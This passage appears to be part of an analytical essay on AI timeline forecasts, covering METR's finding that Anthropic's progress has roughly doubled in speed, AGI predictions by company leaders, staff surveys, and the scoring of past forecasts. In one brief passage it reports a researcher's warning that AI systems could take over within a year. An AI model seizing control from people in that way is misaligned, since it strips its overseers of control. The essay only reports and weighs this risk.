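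| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR had published its revised trend, and new models had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. On a simple trend with a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which is roughly a third of his 18-month change.

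By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, six months later than his overall median.

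Estimates of the current uplift differ widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

Staff surveys are weak evidence on this point. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Randomized experiments are more reliable. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results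 in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain between two models released within months of each other, but it comes from a single task on which success was easy to measure.

The August update also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The revenue, uplift and time horizon methods gave similar dates for an AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors were still very uncertain about the date, and Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

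### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence that changed these forecasts most came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

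Other ways of analyzing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be lower than 1.9 because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a one-time jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

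METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This fits a simple calculation, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the historical rate and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation with METR's figure for all developers gives a pace of only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

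Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80% guess on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes the guess easier to trust. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

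If the estimate is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the fact that progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to

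√(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labor has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, though this figure has the usual problems of self-reports.

The formula also shows how computing power could limit feedback. Ten times as much labor makes discovery only 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 10 times as fast. The limit would be tighter if clever thinking were a poor substitute for running experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

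### The move to 2027

METR's result was unlikely under the AI Futures Model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the probability that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by using several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
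|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

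The straight-line method gives 2027 only because the recent pace is so much faster than the historical one. It doesn't assume that automation will speed up progress any further.

The authors got the February 2027 date by running their model many times with different inputs and discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. The filtered dates deserve less weight than the simpler ones, because a model that gave the observed result a chance of less than 4% may have a fault that discarding runs doesn't fix. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

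The methods also share much of their evidence, since most depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of these dates are too early.

All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

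Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier than people used to think, but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility.

His figure looks more reasonable than "probably". An SAR needs excellent research judgment, and models did badly on judgment in METR's November tests. METR also assesses that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs of such contributions. The AI Futures Project would reply that its forecasts have been too late all year. That record is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but it doesn't show that the slowest parts of research will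 speed up as much as coding has.

### From expert milestones to the average human

TED-AI would almost certainly meet the average-human standard for mental work. "Virtually all" tasks allows for a few exceptions, but a system that couldn't remember last week's meetings could hardly replace every office worker. A 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 would therefore imply at least the same chance of meeting the average-human standard by then.

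An SAR implies less because it only has to excel at AI research. But it would need to learn from its own experiments, so its arrival would suggest that developers had made progress on learning and memory. They could also use it to work on whatever was still missing.

Both dates are for systems inside a company, and Anthropic's fastest progress is already mainly in models that the public can't use. An SAR could exist in 2027, but customers might have to wait until 2028 or later for anything comparable.

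## Forecasts by company leaders, their staff and independent commentators

Much of the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 comes from inside one company, Anthropic. People who work at the leading AI companies can see models and plans that most forecasters can't, but they also benefit if investors and customers believe that AGI is near. In 2026 most of these companies' leaders said that AGI, or something close to it, was at most a few years away, though few of them meant the same thing by it.

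### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chairman of Google DeepMind, used to say AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He shortened this estimate several times in 2026. The first three dates below come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and the last from 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

| Hassabis's statement | Forecast | In calendar years |
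|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026, Stanford | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| December 3, 2026, MIT | Perhaps only a few years | Not specific |

Between June and October, the middle of Hassabis's forecast range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029, a large change for four months. Hunt (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that it is unclear what technical progress changed Hassabis's mind.

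Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and interprets this strictly. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI given only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 would have to work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Hardly any physicist could do that, let alone a typical adult.

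Hassabis said at MIT that current systems still lack consistency, because they make mistakes on basic problems, and originality, because they can't propose a conjecture as new as the Riemann hypothesis was. Most people couldn't propose one either, so only the consistency problem matters for the average-human standard. Anyone who trusts Hassabis's dates should therefore expect AI to meet that standard before those dates.

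OpenAI's leaders have been less precise. In July, chief executive Sam Altman said AGI was very close and GPT-5.6 was almost there, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He also admitted he might be too confident about the company's progress. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

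Three days after the launch, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Brockman's personal view that "we're there". The 80% figure is also hard to interpret, because the remaining 20% could include the hardest problems. The year-end date is at least a forecast of technical readiness, though not of public release.

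On a podcast released on December 6, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. Altman also called for governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a limit could delay the highest milestones but would not stop AI from matching a typical adult.

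Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" for AI systems that can do research at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields at once. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* reports that in February 2026 he was 90% confident that such systems would exist within ten years.

Ten years sounds much later than Hassabis's two or three, but a 90% date is always later than a median. If the chance of success were the same in every year, a 90% chance over ten years would require an annual chance *h* for which

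1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.9

This gives *h* of about 21% and a median of three years, or early 2029. If the 90% probability were instead spread evenly over the decade, the median would be in the second half of 2031. Amodei's statement fits either date, so we can't infer from it whether he expects his geniuses before or after Hassabis expects AGI.

TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has suggested AI could be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028. That is closer to a forecast of automated AI research than of AGI, and "could" may mean anything from a small chance to a near certainty.

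### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had very different expectations for 2030.

| By 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
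| Average share of their own working time that AI could handle | 28% of workers' time | 75% |

The discovery question was one of eight about when AI would do a task as well as a skilled expert. The easiest task was writing an everyday email. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), respondents were supposed to consider only what would be technically possible, whether or not companies would use it.

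The 91% is a share of employees, not a probability. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely, the survey could show 100% agreement even though each of them saw a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen.

The public's figure has other problems. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed anyone who doesn't use the internet. Weighting the answers by age, education, income and other characteristics can't fully correct for that. Only half of the adults got questions about 2030, and the rest got questions about 2027. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% answered "don't know". Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. With them included, only about 31% to 34% of the adults asked expected a Nobel-level discovery. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

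None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points. The public is also moving toward the staff's view. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The change is probably real, and OpenAI launched Astra between the two surveys.

The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, which suggests that the staff's greater optimism doesn't come mainly from knowing about better models that the public hasn't seen. Employees from every department took part, and many of them may know little about the company's research, but they have all seen how AI has changed their own workplace. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical employees would have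 needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

The staff's experience of working like that is useful evidence of how much AI can do in a company that has reorganized itself around it. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, and it doesn't make them good forecasters.

The question about people's own work is more useful for judging when AI will match the average human than the one about Nobel-level discoveries. An AI could make a great discovery and still be unable to remember the previous day's conversation, but doing 80% of a skilled office job for months would be difficult without some kind of memory. Most adults couldn't do these jobs at all. The staff's answers therefore suggest that they expect AI to surpass the average human in most respects by 2030, though the remaining 20% of the work could require the abilities that AI lacks.

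### Researchers inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* helps explain why company researchers and academics disagree. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics and five others. Most of the current employees saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs.

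The division wasn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Researchers are probably more skeptical than this sample suggests. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Some came from searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through recommendations and personal contacts. People who think the subject is silly are unlikely to write papers about it or accept an invitation to discuss it for an hour.

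The participants' main technical doubts were about computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, and whether AI could come up with good research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that a few research ideas matter enormously and most are mediocre, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones.

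This argument has held up fairly well, since models still did badly on research judgment in tests by Epoch AI and METR in November 2026. Hassabis also says AI lacks originality. He and the academics seem to disagree mostly about how long the problem will take to solve.

Other doubts look weaker than they did in 2025. Four participants suggested tracking whether the length of tasks that AI can complete would rise from one or two hours to 40 or more. About 14 months later, the best models reached roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks. Some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

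The interview study cites an older objection from François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, who argued that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would stop AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human understanding. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against this, but a doubling is far less than the runaway improvement he argued against, and the constraints could become tighter later. Even if he is right, AI could still match a typical adult through steady progress alone.

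### The forecasters who moved in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic also persuaded people who don't work for an AI company. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz, who says the term usually means AI that is better than people at approximately everything. If either forecast is right, AI will meet the average-human standard before the end of the decade.

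Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went further. He told Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He wants to pause development until alignment and security are much better. This is a warning about a risk, not a median forecast. Someone who saw only a 10% chance of a takeover within a year could reasonably call for a pause.

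Sentinel, Patel and Christiano don't provide three independent reasons to expect AGI soon. Mowshowitz presents the November changes largely as responses to the same METR report. The people involved also talk to each other; Patel, for example, interviewed Amodei in February and Christiano in November.

Mowshowitz thinks the dates moved in the right direction but too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described faster internal progress, and he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it. People had probably discounted the companies' statements because the companies stood to gain from making them.

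### Private knowledge and commercial interest

How far to discount an insider's statement depends on how likely the insider would have been to make it anyway. Suppose a reader gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 30% chance. An executive then says that AGI is close. If the executive would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 70% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's new estimate should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 36%

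Suppose an independent team inspects the company and reports strong acceleration. If the team would report this 60% of the time when AGI was coming by 2029 and only 20% when it wasn't, the probability of AGI by 2029 rises from 30% to 56%. The team's report is more informative than the executive's statement, even though the executive may know far more, because the team would have been more willing to report disappointing results.

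AI companies face considerable commercial pressure. One participant in the 2025 interviews, a startup founder, said that they "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. 澎湃新闻 cites the company's work as one reason for his shorter AGI timeline. Running the company gives him a close view of what AI can do in biology and a reason to sound optimistic about it.

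Academics have incentives too, but theirs favor skepticism, while those at companies favor optimism. One participant said that people who raise these scenarios at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics could lose their funding for it.

Selection also makes the companies look more unanimous than the evidence warrants. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them, so the groups already differed somewhat before anyone saw a secret model. The four former employees could help separate the effect of selection from that of inside knowledge, because they had seen the companies' work but no longer depended on them. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, which suggests that inside knowledge doesn't always lead to optimism. However, people with doubts may also be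 more likely to leave, and four is a very small number.

A change in somebody's forecast is more informative than the forecast itself, if their interests haven't changed. Hassabis had as much reason to promote his company when he forecast five to ten years as he does now, so his move to two or three years probably reflects something he has seen. Statements that go against the speaker's interests also deserve more weight. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", now wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself, though saying so partly serves his interests because it also advertises how powerful OpenAI's models are.

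Insiders know the most about what their models can do and what they plan to train next, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly everyone else will respond. In August, Altman admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of businesses and people after GPT-4, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He still handles his own email by copying and pasting, although he could use OpenAI's agent instead.

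## How earlier forecasts compared with what happened

Insiders have reasons to exaggerate and outsiders know less, so it helps to compare their past accuracy. Over the last 18 months, AI's measured abilities improved faster than most forecasters expected, but slightly slower than company leaders expected. Over the field's longer history, many confident predictions of human-level AI were too early.

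### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. He writes about AI timelines and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to discuss. LEAP's own reports are broadly consistent with his comparison, though some of the misses look smaller there.

| Measure | Forecasts | What happened |
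|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | By 2030: LEAP experts 75%, public 50%, Todd 97%. By the end of 2026: Todd 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming problems) | 2026: experts 14%, Todd 23%. By the end of 2030: experts 33% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
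| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | About 4% for most forecasters | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the clearest miss. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts thought AI would score 90% or more by 2030, and it did so more than four years before that deadline.

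Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section of the programming test just after the survey closed in December 2025, passing the experts' forecast for 2030 within a few weeks at most. Todd gives 53% for the end of the same year. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard section had only 15 problems, so the two scores mean five and eight problems solved. The experts' forecast was still far too low on either figure.

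Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Forecasting Research dates METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes to May 8, and that measurement exceeded only the public's median forecast. By November the best models had a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours. If their 80% horizon was still about a tenth of that, it was around four hours, which is above all three groups' medians and below Todd's forecast. These spring 2026 forecasts were much closer than the ones from 2025.

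The forecasts of AI use at work were too low because their starting figure was probably too low. LEAP gave its panelists a figure of 2%, from a paper that later revised its estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% were predicting that AI use would double, so they overestimated its growth, which was probably about two fifths.

The revenue figures are harder to dismiss, and they exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, but he thinks that may be too high.

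Overall, the public's forecasts were about as poor as the superforecasters'. Company leaders were only mildly overoptimistic, and someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

### The mathematics milestone

The largest single error was about when AI would solve famous unsolved problems. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. That was four years later than the 2023 survey's date for a similar milestone, so the researchers had moved slightly in the wrong direction. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one.

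AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years before the forecast date. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes as the equations "blowing up". The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

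In 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

These forecasts are awkward to score because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the solution must be published in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Recognition of the earlier solved problem took more than seven years. The official answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no, and a 10% forecast will score well, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

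Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, had read the rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. The experts put it at 10%, which suggests that many of them hadn't read the rule, or had ignored it, and were thinking about the mathematics. Their 10% was a poor forecast about the mathematics.

Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. His main reason was Demis Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half, or by about July 2026. A rival company solved it two months after that, so Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. Most panelists who gave low forecasts either didn't mention his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

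They also made arguments about the problem itself. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but not do this kind of creative work at all. Others said that the training data lacked the necessary ideas, or that language models would need a new architecture. Todd made a milder version of the same mistake by expecting a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

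Forecasters elsewhere did no better. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, from only 17 people, for an AI to solve one independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The time needed for peer review does not explain a gap of nine years. AI researchers had made a similar but smaller error about programming. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

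### Two more sets of scored forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
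| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One event that was given a 2.3% chance is weak evidence of a bad forecast. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but rapid progress in language models caused all four, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures.

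The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So their underestimates of AI progress didn't come from a general habit of underrating technology. Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group's median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

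A survey of a very different group proved more accurate. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too low on cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% against 81%). They expected three leading companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, partly because some thought job losses would alarm people, but only about 0.6% did.

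Forecasters can avoid underestimating AI progress. People who already followed the field closely and took fast progress seriously could predict benchmark results a year ahead with only modest errors.

### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress on each measure with the predicted pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

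Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. Progress on the 80% time horizon was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on whether one corrects an error in the graph the project originally published. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category of predictions, raised February's average from about 65% to 75%.

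The scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those waits by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their own adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

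A scenario that most readers found wildly aggressive predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was smaller than that of the LEAP experts, who underestimated progress in mathematics. The graders were assessing their own predictions, and they judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace, though these are easier to interpret generously.

### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have made overconfident forecasts since the field's early years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

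Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. That range is suspiciously convenient, because it is soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody will hold the predictor to it. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and then-current predictions resembled those that had already failed.

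This is a good reason to distrust round, distant dates given without an argument. It is a weaker reason to distrust a forecast of 2027 or 2028, which rests on measured trends and can be checked soon. The historical record is also lopsided, because until AGI arrives, a prediction can prove too early but not too late.

Recent short-term promises have a mixed record at best. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, and by September five had come due. Four had failed:

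- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
- Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The only correct prediction of the five was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That is a bad score, but the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. It also judged Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists by their employment. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so he was wrong to say that people should stop training them, but that increase doesn't show whether software reads scans better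 than radiologists do.

Large economic effects haven't appeared either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. A US poll of 1,250 employed adults put AI job losses at about 3% of workers, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). That may be too low, because the poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another.

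Todd and most of the other forecasters he compared were right not to expect visible effects on GDP or employment by now. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI found a similar split, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark performance and overestimated computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Whether to move AGI dates earlier

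If forecasters have underestimated AI progress where we can check, they may also be predicting AGI too late. In the simplest version of this argument, someone who expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and saw 94%, assumed too low a growth rate and probably used the same rate to date AGI.

The history of revisions supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates in researcher surveys. In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in 50 years, and by 2024 they expected it in about five. A good forecaster should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, because if she can predict that next year's date will be earlier, she should move it now. But Metaculus dates moved later again in 2025, so the pattern is not reliable enough to assume that the next revision will be earlier.

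There are also good reasons to doubt that errors in forecasting benchmarks carry over to forecasts of AGI dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks only slightly less accurately than people who expected it later. This evidence is limited because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so we can't learn much from the survey about people who expect it in 2060. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report the same test for AGI dates, which would be more useful here.

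A January 2026 forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing that year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The blog's August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. AI had got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad and finished a *Pokémon* game. The review did not automatically raise the odds of the biggest milestones, because the ten tasks were easy to specify and AI is unusually good at such tasks.

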